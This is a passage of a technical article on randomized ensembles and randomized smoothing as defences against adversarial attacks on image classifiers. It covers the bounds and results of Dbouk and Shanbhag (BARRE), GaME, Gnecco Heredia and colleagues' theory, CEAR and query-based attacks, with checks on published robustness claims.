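$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}\;\le\;\eta(\alpha)\;\le\;\eta_M .$$

The lower bound describes the best case for the defender, in which no perturbation fools two members. Wherever the attacker can fool one member, they can also fool every less robust one, but only with a different perturbation. If the defender draws one of the $k$ most robust members with equal probability, the attacker can fool at least one of them on a share $\eta_k$ of the inputs, and succeeds on those inputs with probability $1/k$. The risk is therefore $\eta_k/k$, and the defender chooses the $k$ that minimizes it.

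With risks of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, the three candidates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, so all three members are useful. If the third member's risk were 1, its candidate would be 0.33, and the defender would do better without it. Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest, as a rule of thumb, that member $m+1$ should have at most $1+1/m$ times the risk of member $m$. This rule is strict for the second member, because a network with more than twice the first one's risk can never help.

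Real ensembles are far from the lower bound because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. On inputs where one perturbation fools every member, the attack always succeeds, regardless of the number of members or their probabilities. Adding members therefore helps only on inputs where the attacker has to choose which members to fool. How common these inputs are cannot be determined from the members' individual risks, and no tighter bound is possible given only those risks.

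The upper bound guarantees that sampling is never worse than the weakest member. A voting ensemble that sums its members' scores has no such guarantee, as Dbouk and Shanbhag show with the classifiers $f_1=x_1+x_2$ and $f_2=x_1-x_2$ and two inputs whose true label is positive.

| Input | Score of $f_1$ | Score of $f_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −2 |

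Each classifier is right on one input, and an attacker who can move the inputs by less than 0.7 cannot change that. If the two inputs are equally common, sampling is right half the time. The sum is negative for both inputs, so the voting ensemble is always wrong. The paper adds that voting is not more vulnerable in general.

### A check on the 2020 claim

The lower bound assumes that the defender has chosen the best probabilities. For any particular choice, Dbouk and Shanbhag derive the stricter inequality

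$$\eta(\alpha)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\eta_i-\eta_{i-1})\,\max_{j\ge i}\alpha_j,\qquad \eta_0=0.$$

Each term covers the inputs on which the attacker can fool member $i$ and all weaker members, but none of the stronger ones. The attacker can always target the vulnerable member most likely to be sampled, and so succeeds with at least that member's sampling probability.

This makes it possible to check the result of Pinot and colleagues by arithmetic, without running an attack. They claimed 55% robust accuracy for the pair on CIFAR-10, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the first network's risk is 0.58, like that of their single adversarially trained network, and the second's is 1, then

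$$\eta\;\ge\;0.58\times0.8+(1-0.58)\times0.2\;=\;0.548,$$

and the pair's robust accuracy is at most 45.2%. This figure is a calculation from the published numbers, and neither paper reports it. It relies on the statement by Dbouk and Shanbhag that the second network of such pairs has a risk of 1. With the 46% of the pair's actual first network, the inequality gives the ceiling of 47.6% from the previous section. Other probabilities would not have rescued the claim. With a second network this weak, the ceiling is highest at equal probabilities, where it is 50%.

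Dbouk and Shanbhag also offer a simpler test. If every member except the first has a risk of 1, sampling can improve on the first only when $M$ is at least $1/\eta_1$. The 2020 defence meets this condition on the published CIFAR-10 figures, since it has two members and 1/0.58 is about 1.7, although they write that it violates it. The inequality does rule out the claimed 55%, because it uses the actual probabilities.

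### Finding the best probabilities

As Meunier and colleagues had already shown, the adversarial risk is a convex function of the sampling probabilities. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that it is made up of flat pieces, so that an optimum always lies at one of a limited number of corners. For two members, the defender has to compare only three options: either network alone, or both with equal probability. For three members there are ten options:

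- one member alone (three options);
- two members with probability 1/2 each (three options);
- all three with probability 1/3 each;
- one member with probability 1/2 and the others with 1/4 each (three options).

Uneven mixtures are best when some members share weaknesses. Suppose that on half of the inputs the attacker can fool either the first member or the other two together. On the other half, the attacker can fool the second or the third, but not both. If the three members are sampled with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the attacker succeeds half of the time on the first group and a quarter of the time on the second, so the risk is 0.375, compared with 0.5 for equal probabilities.

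Larger ensembles have too many corners to check, so Dbouk and Shanbhag use much the same search as Meunier and colleagues. They repeatedly attack the current ensemble and shift probability away from the members that err most. They show that the search converges to the optimum if its steps shrink over time and the attack always finds the most damaging perturbation. With a weaker attack, the defender may choose probabilities that are tuned to the attack's flaws, as happened with the 90% probability on the first network.

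### How BARRE trains its members

The formula for two networks implies that a training method should keep both risks low and make $p$ large so that few perturbations fool both networks. BARRE ("Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles") aims to do both by adding one member at a time.

The first member is an ordinary adversarially trained network. Each later member starts as a copy of the one before it. For every batch of training images, the program attacks the whole ensemble, including the new member, and adjusts only the new member's weights so that it classifies the attacked images correctly. The program recomputes the sampling probabilities every ten passes through the training data.

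Unlike the second network in Boosted Adversarial Training, a BARRE member trains on attacks against itself throughout, so it stays robust while learning to compensate for the other members' errors.

Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC to test the ensembles but not to train them. In an experiment with two ResNet-20 networks, they trained the second network with either ARC or the version of PGD that Zhang and colleagues had used against the 2020 pair. Training with ARC gave better accuracy on clean pictures and higher robust accuracy on the training set, but much lower robust accuracy on the test set. They attribute this to the network overfitting to ARC's perturbations of the training pictures.

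### The measured gain

The table compares a single adversarially trained network with three kinds of randomized ensemble on CIFAR-10. One consists of networks adversarially trained independently from different random starting weights. Another uses MRBoost, the margin-boosting method of Zhang and colleagues, which trains members for a voting ensemble, but here the defender samples from those members. All figures are robust accuracies under ARC with a budget of 8/255.

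| Network and ensemble size | Single network | Independent members | MRBoost members, sampled | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 5 members | 41.99% | 45.77% | 46.66% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, 5 members | 46.22% | 49.57% | 48.91% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, 4 members | 48.72% | 51.43% | 51.82% | 52.13% |

On CIFAR-100, BARRE gained 2.8 to 4.1 points over the single network. Its accuracy on clean images was also higher in every case.

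On CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from sampling itself. With ResNet-18, sampling from independently trained members adds 2.7 points, and BARRE's training adds another 0.7. BARRE's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the same with equal probabilities as with optimized ones.

It did matter for the MobileNetV1 ensemble trained with MRBoost, whose fifth member had only 33.4% robust accuracy. The search gave this member a probability of zero and the other four a quarter each, which raised the ensemble's robust accuracy from 48.05% to 48.91%. The rule of thumb would have included the fifth member, since its risk was only 1.1 times that of the fourth. The rule is derived from the best case, in which members share no perturbations, and is too lenient for real networks.

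BARRE's members are individually less robust than independently trained ones, but they complement each other better. The four ResNet-18 members have robust accuracies of 48.7%, 46.5%, 45.9% and 43.1%, an average of 46.0%. An attacker who could see each draw in advance would reduce the ensemble's robust accuracy to this average. Hiding the draw raises it to 52.1%, a gain of 6.1 points. For independently trained members, the average is 48.6% and the gain is only 2.8 points.

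These gains are small compared with what the theory permits. For the four BARRE members, the measured risk is 0.479 and the lower bound is 0.569/4, or 0.142. These networks could not reach that bound, because it corresponds to a robust accuracy of 85.8% and the ensemble's accuracy on clean pictures is only 83.5%.

The two-network formula shows how much the members' weaknesses overlap. After BARRE had trained only two ResNet-18 members, with robust accuracies of 48.72% and 46.48%, equal sampling gave 50.51%. Solving the formula for $p$ gives

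$$p=0.5128+0.5352-2\times0.4949\approx0.058.$$

ARC could fool each network on more than half of the test pictures, but it had to choose which one to fool on only about 6%. The same calculation gives 5.6% for ResNet-20 and 5.9% for MobileNetV1. An attacker seldom has to make this choice, even when the members are trained to have different weaknesses.

### Sampling compared with voting

Randomized ensembles compare well with voting ensembles when computation is limited. A voting ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks trained with MRBoost reached 52.15% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as BARRE's 52.13%, but it needed 4.4 billion operations per image instead of 1.1 billion. The voting ensemble's accuracy was identical with three members and with four, so the defender could drop the fourth, which reduces BARRE's computational advantage from fourfold to threefold. Voting was also more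 accurate on clean images, at 85.1% against 83.5%.

BARRE can also replace a larger single network. Five ResNet-20s sampled at random had a robust accuracy of 47.35% with 81 million operations per picture, compared with 46.22% for a single MobileNetV1 with 312 million. Five MobileNetV1s also had a higher robust accuracy than a single ResNet-18 that needed more than three times as much computation. Both larger networks were more accurate on clean pictures, by 2.7 and 1.4 points respectively.

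### How secure the gain is

Differences of a few points depend on how close the attack comes to the most damaging perturbation. Dbouk and Shanbhag strengthened ARC for these tests by visiting the members in random order rather than in order of probability. The table shows why the choice of attack matters for the ResNet-18 ensembles.

| Attack | Independent members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attack on the average loss | 64.37% | 66.39% |
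| Averaged-loss PGD | 54.50% | 54.52% |
| PGD with averaged probabilities | 54.49% | 54.07% |
| ARC, original order | 52.42% | 53.62% |
| ARC, random order | 51.43% | 52.13% |

Averaged-loss PGD overstates BARRE's robustness by at least 2.4 points, far less than the 20 points for the CIFAR-10 pair in the previous section. Adversarial training of every member seems to reduce this error. But BARRE's lead over independent training changes with the attack. It is 1.2 points under the original ARC and 0.7 under the stronger version, while the independently trained members are slightly ahead under PGD with averaged probabilities. A lead this small is weak evidence that BARRE's training is better.

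The lead over the single network is larger, but a stronger attack might erase it too. On other adversarially trained ensembles, the lattice climber attack lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points more than the original ARC. The same drop would take BARRE from 53.6% to 48.7%, the single network's accuracy under ARC. With the smallest drop measured on those ensembles, 3.8 points, BARRE would keep a lead of about one point. These are rough estimates, because the ensembles differ and a stronger attack might also lower the single network's accuracy. The gain for ResNet-18 may therefore be well below 3.4 points.

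### Mixing existing defences as a game

A defender can also mix defences that already exist, without training the members to work together. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* proposed a way to find the probabilities for such a mixture, called GaME. On CIFAR-10 it chose among seven defences:

- BaRT with one random transformation, and BaRT with five;
- a ResNet and a vision transformer, both trained with a mild form of adversarial training;
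- two spiking neural networks, whose units use a different, non-differentiable kind of activation;
- Trash is Treasure, which runs an attack on one network to alter each incoming picture, then classifies the result with a second network.

GaME's inventors attacked each defence alone, using MIME for the randomized ones and Auto-PGD for the others. They also attacked every pair of defences together with a method called MAGE, which follows a weighted sum of the defences' gradients. They then measured how accurately each defence classified the pictures that each attack had produced. With $R_{d,a}$ for the accuracy of defence $d$ under attack $a$ and $\lambda_d$ for the probability of drawing $d$, they solved

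$$\max_{\lambda,\,r}\; r\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_d\lambda_d R_{d,a}\ge r\;\text{ for every listed attack } a.$$

The solution gives the mixture with the highest guaranteed accuracy $r$ against the listed attacks. Because the list is finite, a standard linear program finds this mixture quickly. For each attack, the experiments used 800 pictures to compute the mixture and another 200 to test it.

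Mixing the defences was attractive because adversarial examples made for one fooled another only about 22% of the time on average. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any listed attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, GaME chose among four defences.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single defence | 45% | 11% |
| One defence, drawn with equal probabilities | 51.6% | 18.3% |
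| One defence, drawn with GaME's probabilities | 56.4% | 22.4% |
| Random group of defences that votes | up to 62.9% | up to 24.5% |
| Random group that can also flag attacks | 82.3% | 57.4% |

With one defence per picture, GaME gained 11 points over the best single defence on CIFAR-10. The gain may be only about 4 points, because another table in the same paper lists that single defence at 52% instead of 45%. The higher figures require the defender to run several defences on each picture. The 82.3% also depends on a more generous measure of success. When labels tie for the most votes, the group flags the picture as adversarial, and the test counts a flagged attack as a success for the defender.

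### Attacks missing from the list

GaME's guarantee covers only the attacks in its table. Its attacker can only choose from sets of images made in advance, without regard to the final probabilities, so it cannot tailor a perturbation to the mixture. The result is therefore an upper bound on the mixture's robust accuracy against a white-box attacker, which may be much lower.

On CIFAR-10, for example, GaME's best mixture gives a probability of 27% to a spiking network that Auto-PGD fools every time. This makes sense within the game, because the listed attacks that defeat this network leave most of the others largely intact. It becomes a weakness if some perturbation can fool the spiking network and several other members at once.

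The reported accuracy of 56.4% is consistent with the inequality that ruled out the 2020 claim. The most robust defence has a risk of 0.55 and is sampled with probability 0.365, and the spiking network has the highest probability among the rest, 0.27. The mixture's risk is therefore at least 0.55 × 0.365 + 0.45 × 0.27 = 0.32, so its accuracy could be as high as 68%. Only stronger joint attacks could show whether the mixture actually achieves 56.4%.

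The listed attacks could be considerably stronger. MIME used ten steps with ten draws each, whereas the attack of Sitawarin and colleagues on a similar defence needed more than a thousand steps to level off. MAGE targeted no more than two defences at once. The GaME paper also tested MAGE on three undefended networks together, which kept between 32% and 63% accuracy, and concluded that MAGE does not scale well beyond two models.

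Their own work on detection shows how much one additional attack can change the results. On Tiny ImageNet, their detector made of two undefended networks correctly classified or flagged 85.3% of the pictures that MAGE produced. They then designed MAGE-D, a version that pushes the networks towards the same wrong label so that their votes agree, and the detector's success rate fell to zero.

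## Whether a deterministic classifier can match a random one

A randomized ensemble can be more robust than every classifier in it. In the linear example that misled averaged-loss PGD, each of the two classifiers had a robust accuracy of zero, and choosing between them with equal probability raised it to 50%. Pinot and colleagues argued more broadly that a random classifier can outperform any deterministic one. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved that, with two classes, every random classifier has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust, which seems to contradict Pinot and colleagues' claim.

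The two results are consistent. The theorem of Pinot and colleagues requires that the attacker be penalized for altering inputs, while the later theorem assumes no penalty. Choosing between two classifiers at random can also do better than either one alone but worse than a third classifier. In the linear example, the rule "answer positive if either classifier does" is always right, because the attacker can never fool both at once.

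### When mixing beats the base set

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the classifiers from which the defender may draw the base set. For each input, they define a "matching penny gap". This is the probability of drawing a member that the attacker can fool, minus the largest probability of members that a single perturbation can fool together. In the linear example the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. They prove that

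$$\text{risk of the mixture}=\text{average risk of its members}-\text{average gap}.$$

The mixture therefore has a lower risk than every classifier in the base set exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the lowest risk in the base set. When the base set contains only two classifiers and the mixture uses each with equal probability, this is the condition that Dbouk and Shanbhag found.

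The gap can be as large as 1. Suppose the only input is a positive one at the centre of a disc that the attacker can reach, and each classifier in the base set is wrong on or beyond a line tangent to the disc. The attacker can fool each classifier only at the point where its line touches the disc, and this point differs between classifiers. If the defender draws the line's direction uniformly at random, the attacker has probability 0 of choosing the right point, so the risk is 0, although each classifier alone has a risk of 1.

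The gap is always zero, and mixing the classifiers gains nothing, if the members' positive regions are nested. A perturbation that moves a negative input into the smallest region also moves it into all the larger ones, so the attacker never has to choose which member to fool.

### Turning a random classifier into a fixed one

With two classes, a random classifier amounts to a function $h(x)$ that gives the probability of the positive label. For any threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, let $h^\alpha$ be the deterministic classifier that answers "positive" when $h(x)>\alpha$. With $R$ for adversarial risk, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that

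$$R(h)\;\ge\;\int_0^1 R(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha\;\ge\;\inf_\alpha R(h^\alpha).$$

The proof treats the random classifier as a mixture of its threshold classifiers. If the defender draws $\alpha$ uniformly and answers with $h^\alpha$, the answer is positive with probability $h(x)$. The positive regions of the threshold classifiers are nested, so for a positive input, the permitted perturbation that minimises $h$ fools every threshold classifier that any permitted perturbation could fool. The gap is therefore zero, and the mixture's risk is the average of its members' risks. At least one member must then have a risk no higher than the mixture's.

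Each threshold classifier of a randomized ensemble is a weighted vote among the ensemble's members. With $M$ equally likely members, there are $M$ such votes, which require at least $1, 2, \ldots, M$ members, respectively, to predict the positive class.

A small example from the paper has four inputs on a plane and an attacker who can move each by a distance of 1. The classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$ are mirror images with straight boundaries:

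$$f_{1,2}(x)=\pm0.825\,x_1+0.565\,x_2+0.537.$$

The table shows how often the best attack succeeds.

| Input | True label | Share | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Coin toss | Positive if both say so | Positive if either says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | positive | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | negative | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | negative | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
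| (0, −2) | negative | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Adversarial risk | | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The coin toss has a risk of 1/4, lower than that of any classifier in the base set, since no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3. The two votes in the last columns have risks of 0 and 1/2, which average to 1/4, as the theorem requires. The positive region of the vote with zero risk is a wedge between two lines, which no single linear classifier can produce.

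The deterministic counterpart may therefore lie outside the base set. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that, with two classes, random sampling never improves robustness if the base set contains a classifier for every union and every intersection of its members' positive regions. Linear classifiers do not meet this condition, and networks of a fixed size are not guaranteed to. A vote among several networks is in effect a larger network, and the theorem compares only robustness, not the extra computation.

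It also does not show that the usual majority vote is the right threshold. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's example of summed scores doing worse than sampling, labelling an input positive if either classifier did would have been right on both inputs. The defender has to find the right threshold, which requires a reliable attack.

### Three classes

With three classes the theorem fails. The smallest counterexample, which Gnecco Heredia and colleagues credit to Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, has three equally likely points, each with its own label, at the corners of a triangle. The attacker can move any two of them to a common location, but not all three. This is the case, for example, when the attacker has a budget of 1 in the Euclidean norm and the triangle is equilateral with sides of 1.9.

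A deterministic classifier gives only one label at each location, so where the attacker can bring two points together, it mislabels at least one of them. At most one point can therefore be safe, and the best possible risk is 2/3. A random classifier can give each of the two labels with probability 1/2 at every shared location. Each point then gets its correct label at least half the time, and the risk is 1/2. No random classifier can do better, because where two points meet, the probabilities of their correct labels can't add up to more than 1.

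A randomized ensemble of six classifiers can achieve a risk of 1/2, while the best deterministic classifier has a risk of 2/3. Each member ranks the three classes in a different order and, where points from two classes could meet, predicts the class it ranks higher. Every member has a risk of 2/3 on its own, but drawing one of the six at random lowers the risk to 1/2.

Thresholds don't help the deterministic classifier here, because a point is safe only if its label wins at both of the locations it shares with the other points. Suppose the first label beats the second and the second beats the third. Then only the first point can be safe, and only if its label also beats the third. If the third label beats the first instead, no point is safe.

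### Conflicts as a graph

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this example to any finite set of labelled points. Two points are in conflict if they have different labels and the attacker can move both to the same location, so they are at most twice the budget apart. The conflict graph joins every such pair. The conflict hypergraph also records larger groups of points, all with different labels, that the attacker can move to the same location.

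Write $\omega_i$ for the probability of point $i$ and $q_i$ for the probability that it gets its correct label under the best attack. The highest possible robust accuracy is

$$\max_q\;\sum_i\omega_i q_i\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le1\;\text{ for every recorded group } e.$$

For a deterministic classifier, every $q_i$ must be 0 or 1, so the problem is to choose the most valuable set of points with at most one from each group. A random classifier can also use values in between. The difference between the two optima is the most that randomization can gain over the best deterministic classifier, however complicated.

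In the triangle, the best robust accuracy is 1/3 for a deterministic classifier and 1/2 for a random one. In a ring of five equally likely points, each in conflict only with its two neighbours, a deterministic classifier can protect at most two points, for a robust accuracy of 2/5, while a random one can give every point its correct label half of the time.

For a given set of labelled points, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomization strictly helps under some assignment of probabilities if and only if the points contain at least one of these patterns:

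- a group in which every two points are in conflict, but which the attacker can't bring together at one location, as in the triangle;
- a ring of five, seven or a larger odd number of points in which each conflicts only with its neighbours, or the reverse pattern, in which each conflicts with every point except its neighbours.

With two classes, neither case can occur, because three points can't all have different labels, and the labels around a ring must alternate, so its length is even. This proves the two-class result again for finite data.

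Even when a set of points contains one of the patterns, whether randomization helps depends on the probabilities of the points. In the triangle, it helps only if each corner has a probability below one half. If one corner has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the best strategy is to protect the likely corner every time, and randomization gains nothing. A program can quickly check whether a set of points contains one of the patterns, but deciding whether the gain reaches a given size is computationally hard in general.

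Randomizing a classifier can greatly reduce its adversarial risk. Suppose there are $K$ classes with one equally likely point each, and the attacker can move any two of the points, but never three, to the same input. A deterministic classifier can then protect only one point, while a random one can protect every point with probability $1/2$. Randomizing therefore lowers the risk by $1/2-1/K$. With ten classes, the risk falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

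This arrangement and the triangle both require something like the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm, which most tests use, the points within the attacker's reach form a box. If every two of these boxes overlap, they all share a point, so only the ring patterns remain. The paper proves that these patterns can also give gains arbitrarily close to 1/2, but its proof uses points constructed for the purpose, in spaces of whatever dimension they require.

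### What finite data leave out

The distribution of real pictures covers far more than a finite list of points, so a classifier that is optimal on the listed points may do badly on new ones. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues expect that extending the theory to general distributions would require other tools, probably from optimal transport.

The theory also allows every possible classifier, and the gain it describes comes only from conflicts in the data. Under the usual CIFAR-10 budget, two pictures conflict only if each of their colour values differs by at most 16 out of 255. Such pictures would look almost identical, so conflicts between different classes are probably rare. If there are none, some deterministic classifier has zero adversarial risk. The gains that Dbouk and Shanbhag measured for BARRE are therefore more likely to come from the limits of trained networks than from rings or triangles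 in the data.

### Randomized smoothing

A defender who wants a fixed answer from a random classifier can run it many times and take a vote, as randomized smoothing does with Gaussian noise. For a base classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier returns

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

With two classes, $g$ is the threshold classifier with $\alpha=1/2$ for the random classifier that adds noise once. It also has a guarantee for any number of classes. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, restate a result of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter from 2019: the label can't change as long as the Euclidean length of the perturbation is below

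$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(1-p_A)\Big)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The reason is that the perturbation only shifts the centre of the noise, and the distributions of noisy pictures before and after the shift still overlap heavily. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift separates the pictures that get the winning label from the rest. After a shift of length $d$, the probability of that label is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $d$ reaches $R$.

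The same bound shows how the vote differs from a single noisy draw. The table assumes that the winning label is correct and uses $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, which give a radius of 0.64.

| Length of the perturbation | Single draw correct with probability at least | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | correct |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | correct |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | correct |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | no guarantee |

Inside the radius, the vote avoids all the errors that a single draw would make. Beyond it, an attacker may be able to make the vote wrong every time, while a single draw is still sometimes right.

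No program can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the vote uses samples. One batch of noisy copies determines the most common label. A second batch gives a lower confidence limit for that label's probability, and the classifier abstains if the limit is not above one half. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability, for example 99.9%. Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

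Certificates in the Euclidean norm cover little of the usual CIFAR-10 test. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Certifying a picture against it with $\sigma=0.5$ would require the classifier to give the correct label on at least 99.97% of noisy copies.

### Fixing the random draws in advance

Smoothing still draws new noise for every answer. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, proposed a way to remove the randomness. The defender makes $t$ random draws once, stores them, and labels every input by majority vote over those same draws.

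For an input $x$ with label $y$, let $e(x,y)$ be the random classifier's probability of error under the worst permitted perturbation. Suppose this is below $1/2-\eta$. For any particular perturbation, the chance that a majority of the stored draws is wrong then shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows. If the attacker has $N$ perturbations to choose from, adding up these chances shows that

$$t=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

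draws are enough to protect the input against all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. The fixed vote's adversarial risk is then at most $\delta$ plus the share of inputs on which $e(x,y)\ge1/2-\eta$.

A majority vote over many draws can have about twice the random classifier's risk. Suppose a random classifier under attack errs with probability 0.6 on a third of the inputs and never on the rest. Its risk is 0.2, and the vote raises it to about a third. The vote can also lower the risk. If the classifier instead errs with probability 0.4 on half of the inputs and never on the rest, its risk is again 0.2, but the vote reduces it almost to zero.

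Digital images have a finite number of possible perturbations, as the theorem requires, but that number is enormous. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can change in 17 ways. For $\eta=0.1$, the formula requires about 87 million stored draws. If only a few draws were stored, the attacker could overfit to them, much as the Carlini–Wagner attack overfitted to 21 fixed resizing patterns.

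In a defence by Dong and Xu, 75% of the filters in a network's first layer are random and untrained, with new ones for each answer. Ahmadi and colleagues modified this defence by fixing the filters before training. They trained a separate network for each of 11 choices of filters and let the networks vote. This voting ensemble goes beyond the theorem, which uses a single trained classifier.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 11 fixed sets of filters | 30 fresh draws |
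|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| One-step attack | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

In these figures, fixing the randomness does not lower robust accuracy and may raise it slightly. However, AutoAttack is weaker than plain PGD against both defences, when it should be at least as strong. For fresh draws, this could be because AutoAttack stops at a chance misclassification, but the vote over fixed filters is deterministic, so something else must have weakened the attack there. The true robust accuracies could be well below these values.

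### CEAR: what its certificate covers

CEAR ("Certified Ensemble Adversarial Robustness") combines an ensemble with smoothing. Sadig and colleagues train five networks on noisy pictures, each with a different amount of noise, and use softened labels from a teacher network. To classify an input, CEAR runs each network on a noisy copy and combines their probabilities. The RW version gives more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy.

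The certificate applies to a smoothed version of this ensemble, which uses the whole ensemble as the base classifier $f$ and takes a vote over its outputs on many noisy copies of the input. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it applies here unchanged. The certificate does not cover CEAR's ordinary prediction, which uses only one noisy run of each network.

The table gives CIFAR-10 certified accuracy, which is the share of images the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $R$. SWEEN is an earlier smoothed ensemble.

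| Noise σ and radius R | Single network | SWEEN | CEAR (RW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, R = 0.5 | 37% | 46% | 49% |
| σ = 0.5, R = 1 | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| σ = 1, R = 1 | 11% | 16% | 20% |
| σ = 1, R = 1.75 | 3% | 6% | 10% |

CEAR leads SWEEN by three or four points. SWEEN provides more than half of CEAR's gain over a single network in the first three rows, and three of the seven points in the last row. Ordinary classification also takes about five times as long as with one network. The larger radii require heavy noise, and with $\sigma=1$ CEAR labels only 47% of pictures correctly even without an attack.

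The paper reports that the single network's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rises from 7% at a radius of 0.4 to 9% at 0.5. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because every picture certified at the larger radius is also certified at the smaller one. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little.

The claim that CEAR resists gradient-based white-box attacks is empirical. Sadig and colleagues ran three attacks from AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 0.03. They report that the attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time against a single smoothed network, 60.1% against SWEEN and 46.0% against CEAR. But they attacked the single network directly, while for the ensembles they attacked one member at a time and measured how well the resulting adversarial examples transferred to the ensemble. They report no joint attack on all five networks and no averaging over the noise.

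Such a test can be misleading. The DVERGE ensemble's members resisted most of the adversarial examples made for one another, yet ARC removed most of the ensemble's accuracy. CEAR's certificate doesn't provide the missing evidence of robustness either. A maximum-norm budget of 0.03 allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.66, and the smoothed ensemble's certified accuracy is 15% at a radius of 1.5 and 10% at 1.75.

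## Random answers against attackers who can only send queries

An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient, or a substitute for it, from a limited number of the classifier's answers. Randomness therefore hinders this attacker much more than a white-box one. In one set of tests on ImageNet, noise far too weak to stop a white-box attack cut the average success rate of six query-based attacks from 88% to 10%. Attackers can recover much of that loss by taking larger steps and repeating queries.

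### How the attacks learn from answers

A score-based attack computes the margin $f(x)$ (the correct class's score minus the highest other score) and tries to push it below zero, where the label changes. Some attacks estimate the gradient of the margin. The attacker picks a random direction $u$, asks for the scores at $x$ and at the nearby point $x+\mu u$, and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u .$$

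The average of $\hat g$ over many directions approximates the gradient, which the attacker uses in PGD. Natural evolution strategies (NES) is a basic attack of this kind. The Bandit attack uses fewer queries by assuming that the gradient is similar between consecutive steps and neighbouring pixels.

Random search needs no gradient. The attacker tries a change to the picture, queries the classifier for the new scores, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The Square attack recolours a square patch at a random position, and SignHunter flips the direction in which it has shifted a group of pixels.

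Label-only attacks usually start from a heavily distorted image that the classifier gets wrong and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. HopSkipJump, for example, finds a point on the boundary between two labels by binary search, checks the labels of nearby points to estimate which way the boundary faces, and uses this estimate to find a boundary point closer to the original.

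All these attacks assume that two answers differ only because the two pictures differ. If the classifier is random, the difference also contains noise. Label-only attacks are sensitive to this noise because they work close to the decision boundary, where a tiny disturbance changes the label. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) measured this on CIFAR-10 with noise of standard deviation 0.01 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise changed the label on only 2.1% of clean pictures, which represent ordinary use, but on about 25% of the queries that four label-only attacks sent.

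Random search can also get stuck. Suppose the true margin is 0.30, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the attack stores the lowest margin it has measured. After 100 unsuccessful proposals, noise alone will have lowered that record to about 0.25. A proposal that lowers the true margin by 0.005 then looks like a failure. The attacker can avoid this by using extra queries to measure the current picture's scores again before each comparison.

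### The cost of one direction

Suppose the margin changes by 0.5 per unit of movement in some direction, and the attacker takes a step of 0.01. The two answers then differ by a signal of 0.005. Without noise, two queries measure it exactly. If every answer contains independent noise with standard deviation $s$, and the attacker averages $n$ answers at each of the two points, the signal-to-noise ratio is

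$$\frac{0.005}{s\sqrt{2/n}} .$$

At a ratio of 2, the attacker gets the sign right about 98% of the time. With $s=0.02$, reaching this ratio takes 128 answers per point, or 256 queries for one direction. A budget of 10,000 queries would cover 39 directions, far fewer than the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image.

An attacker can overcome the randomness with far fewer queries by taking a larger step than by adding repeats. With a step of 0.05 the signal is five times as large, and six answers per point are enough. The number of repeats needed is inversely proportional to the square of the step size. However, the margin of a real network is curved, so a difference measured over a long step is a less accurate estimate of the slope at the starting point.

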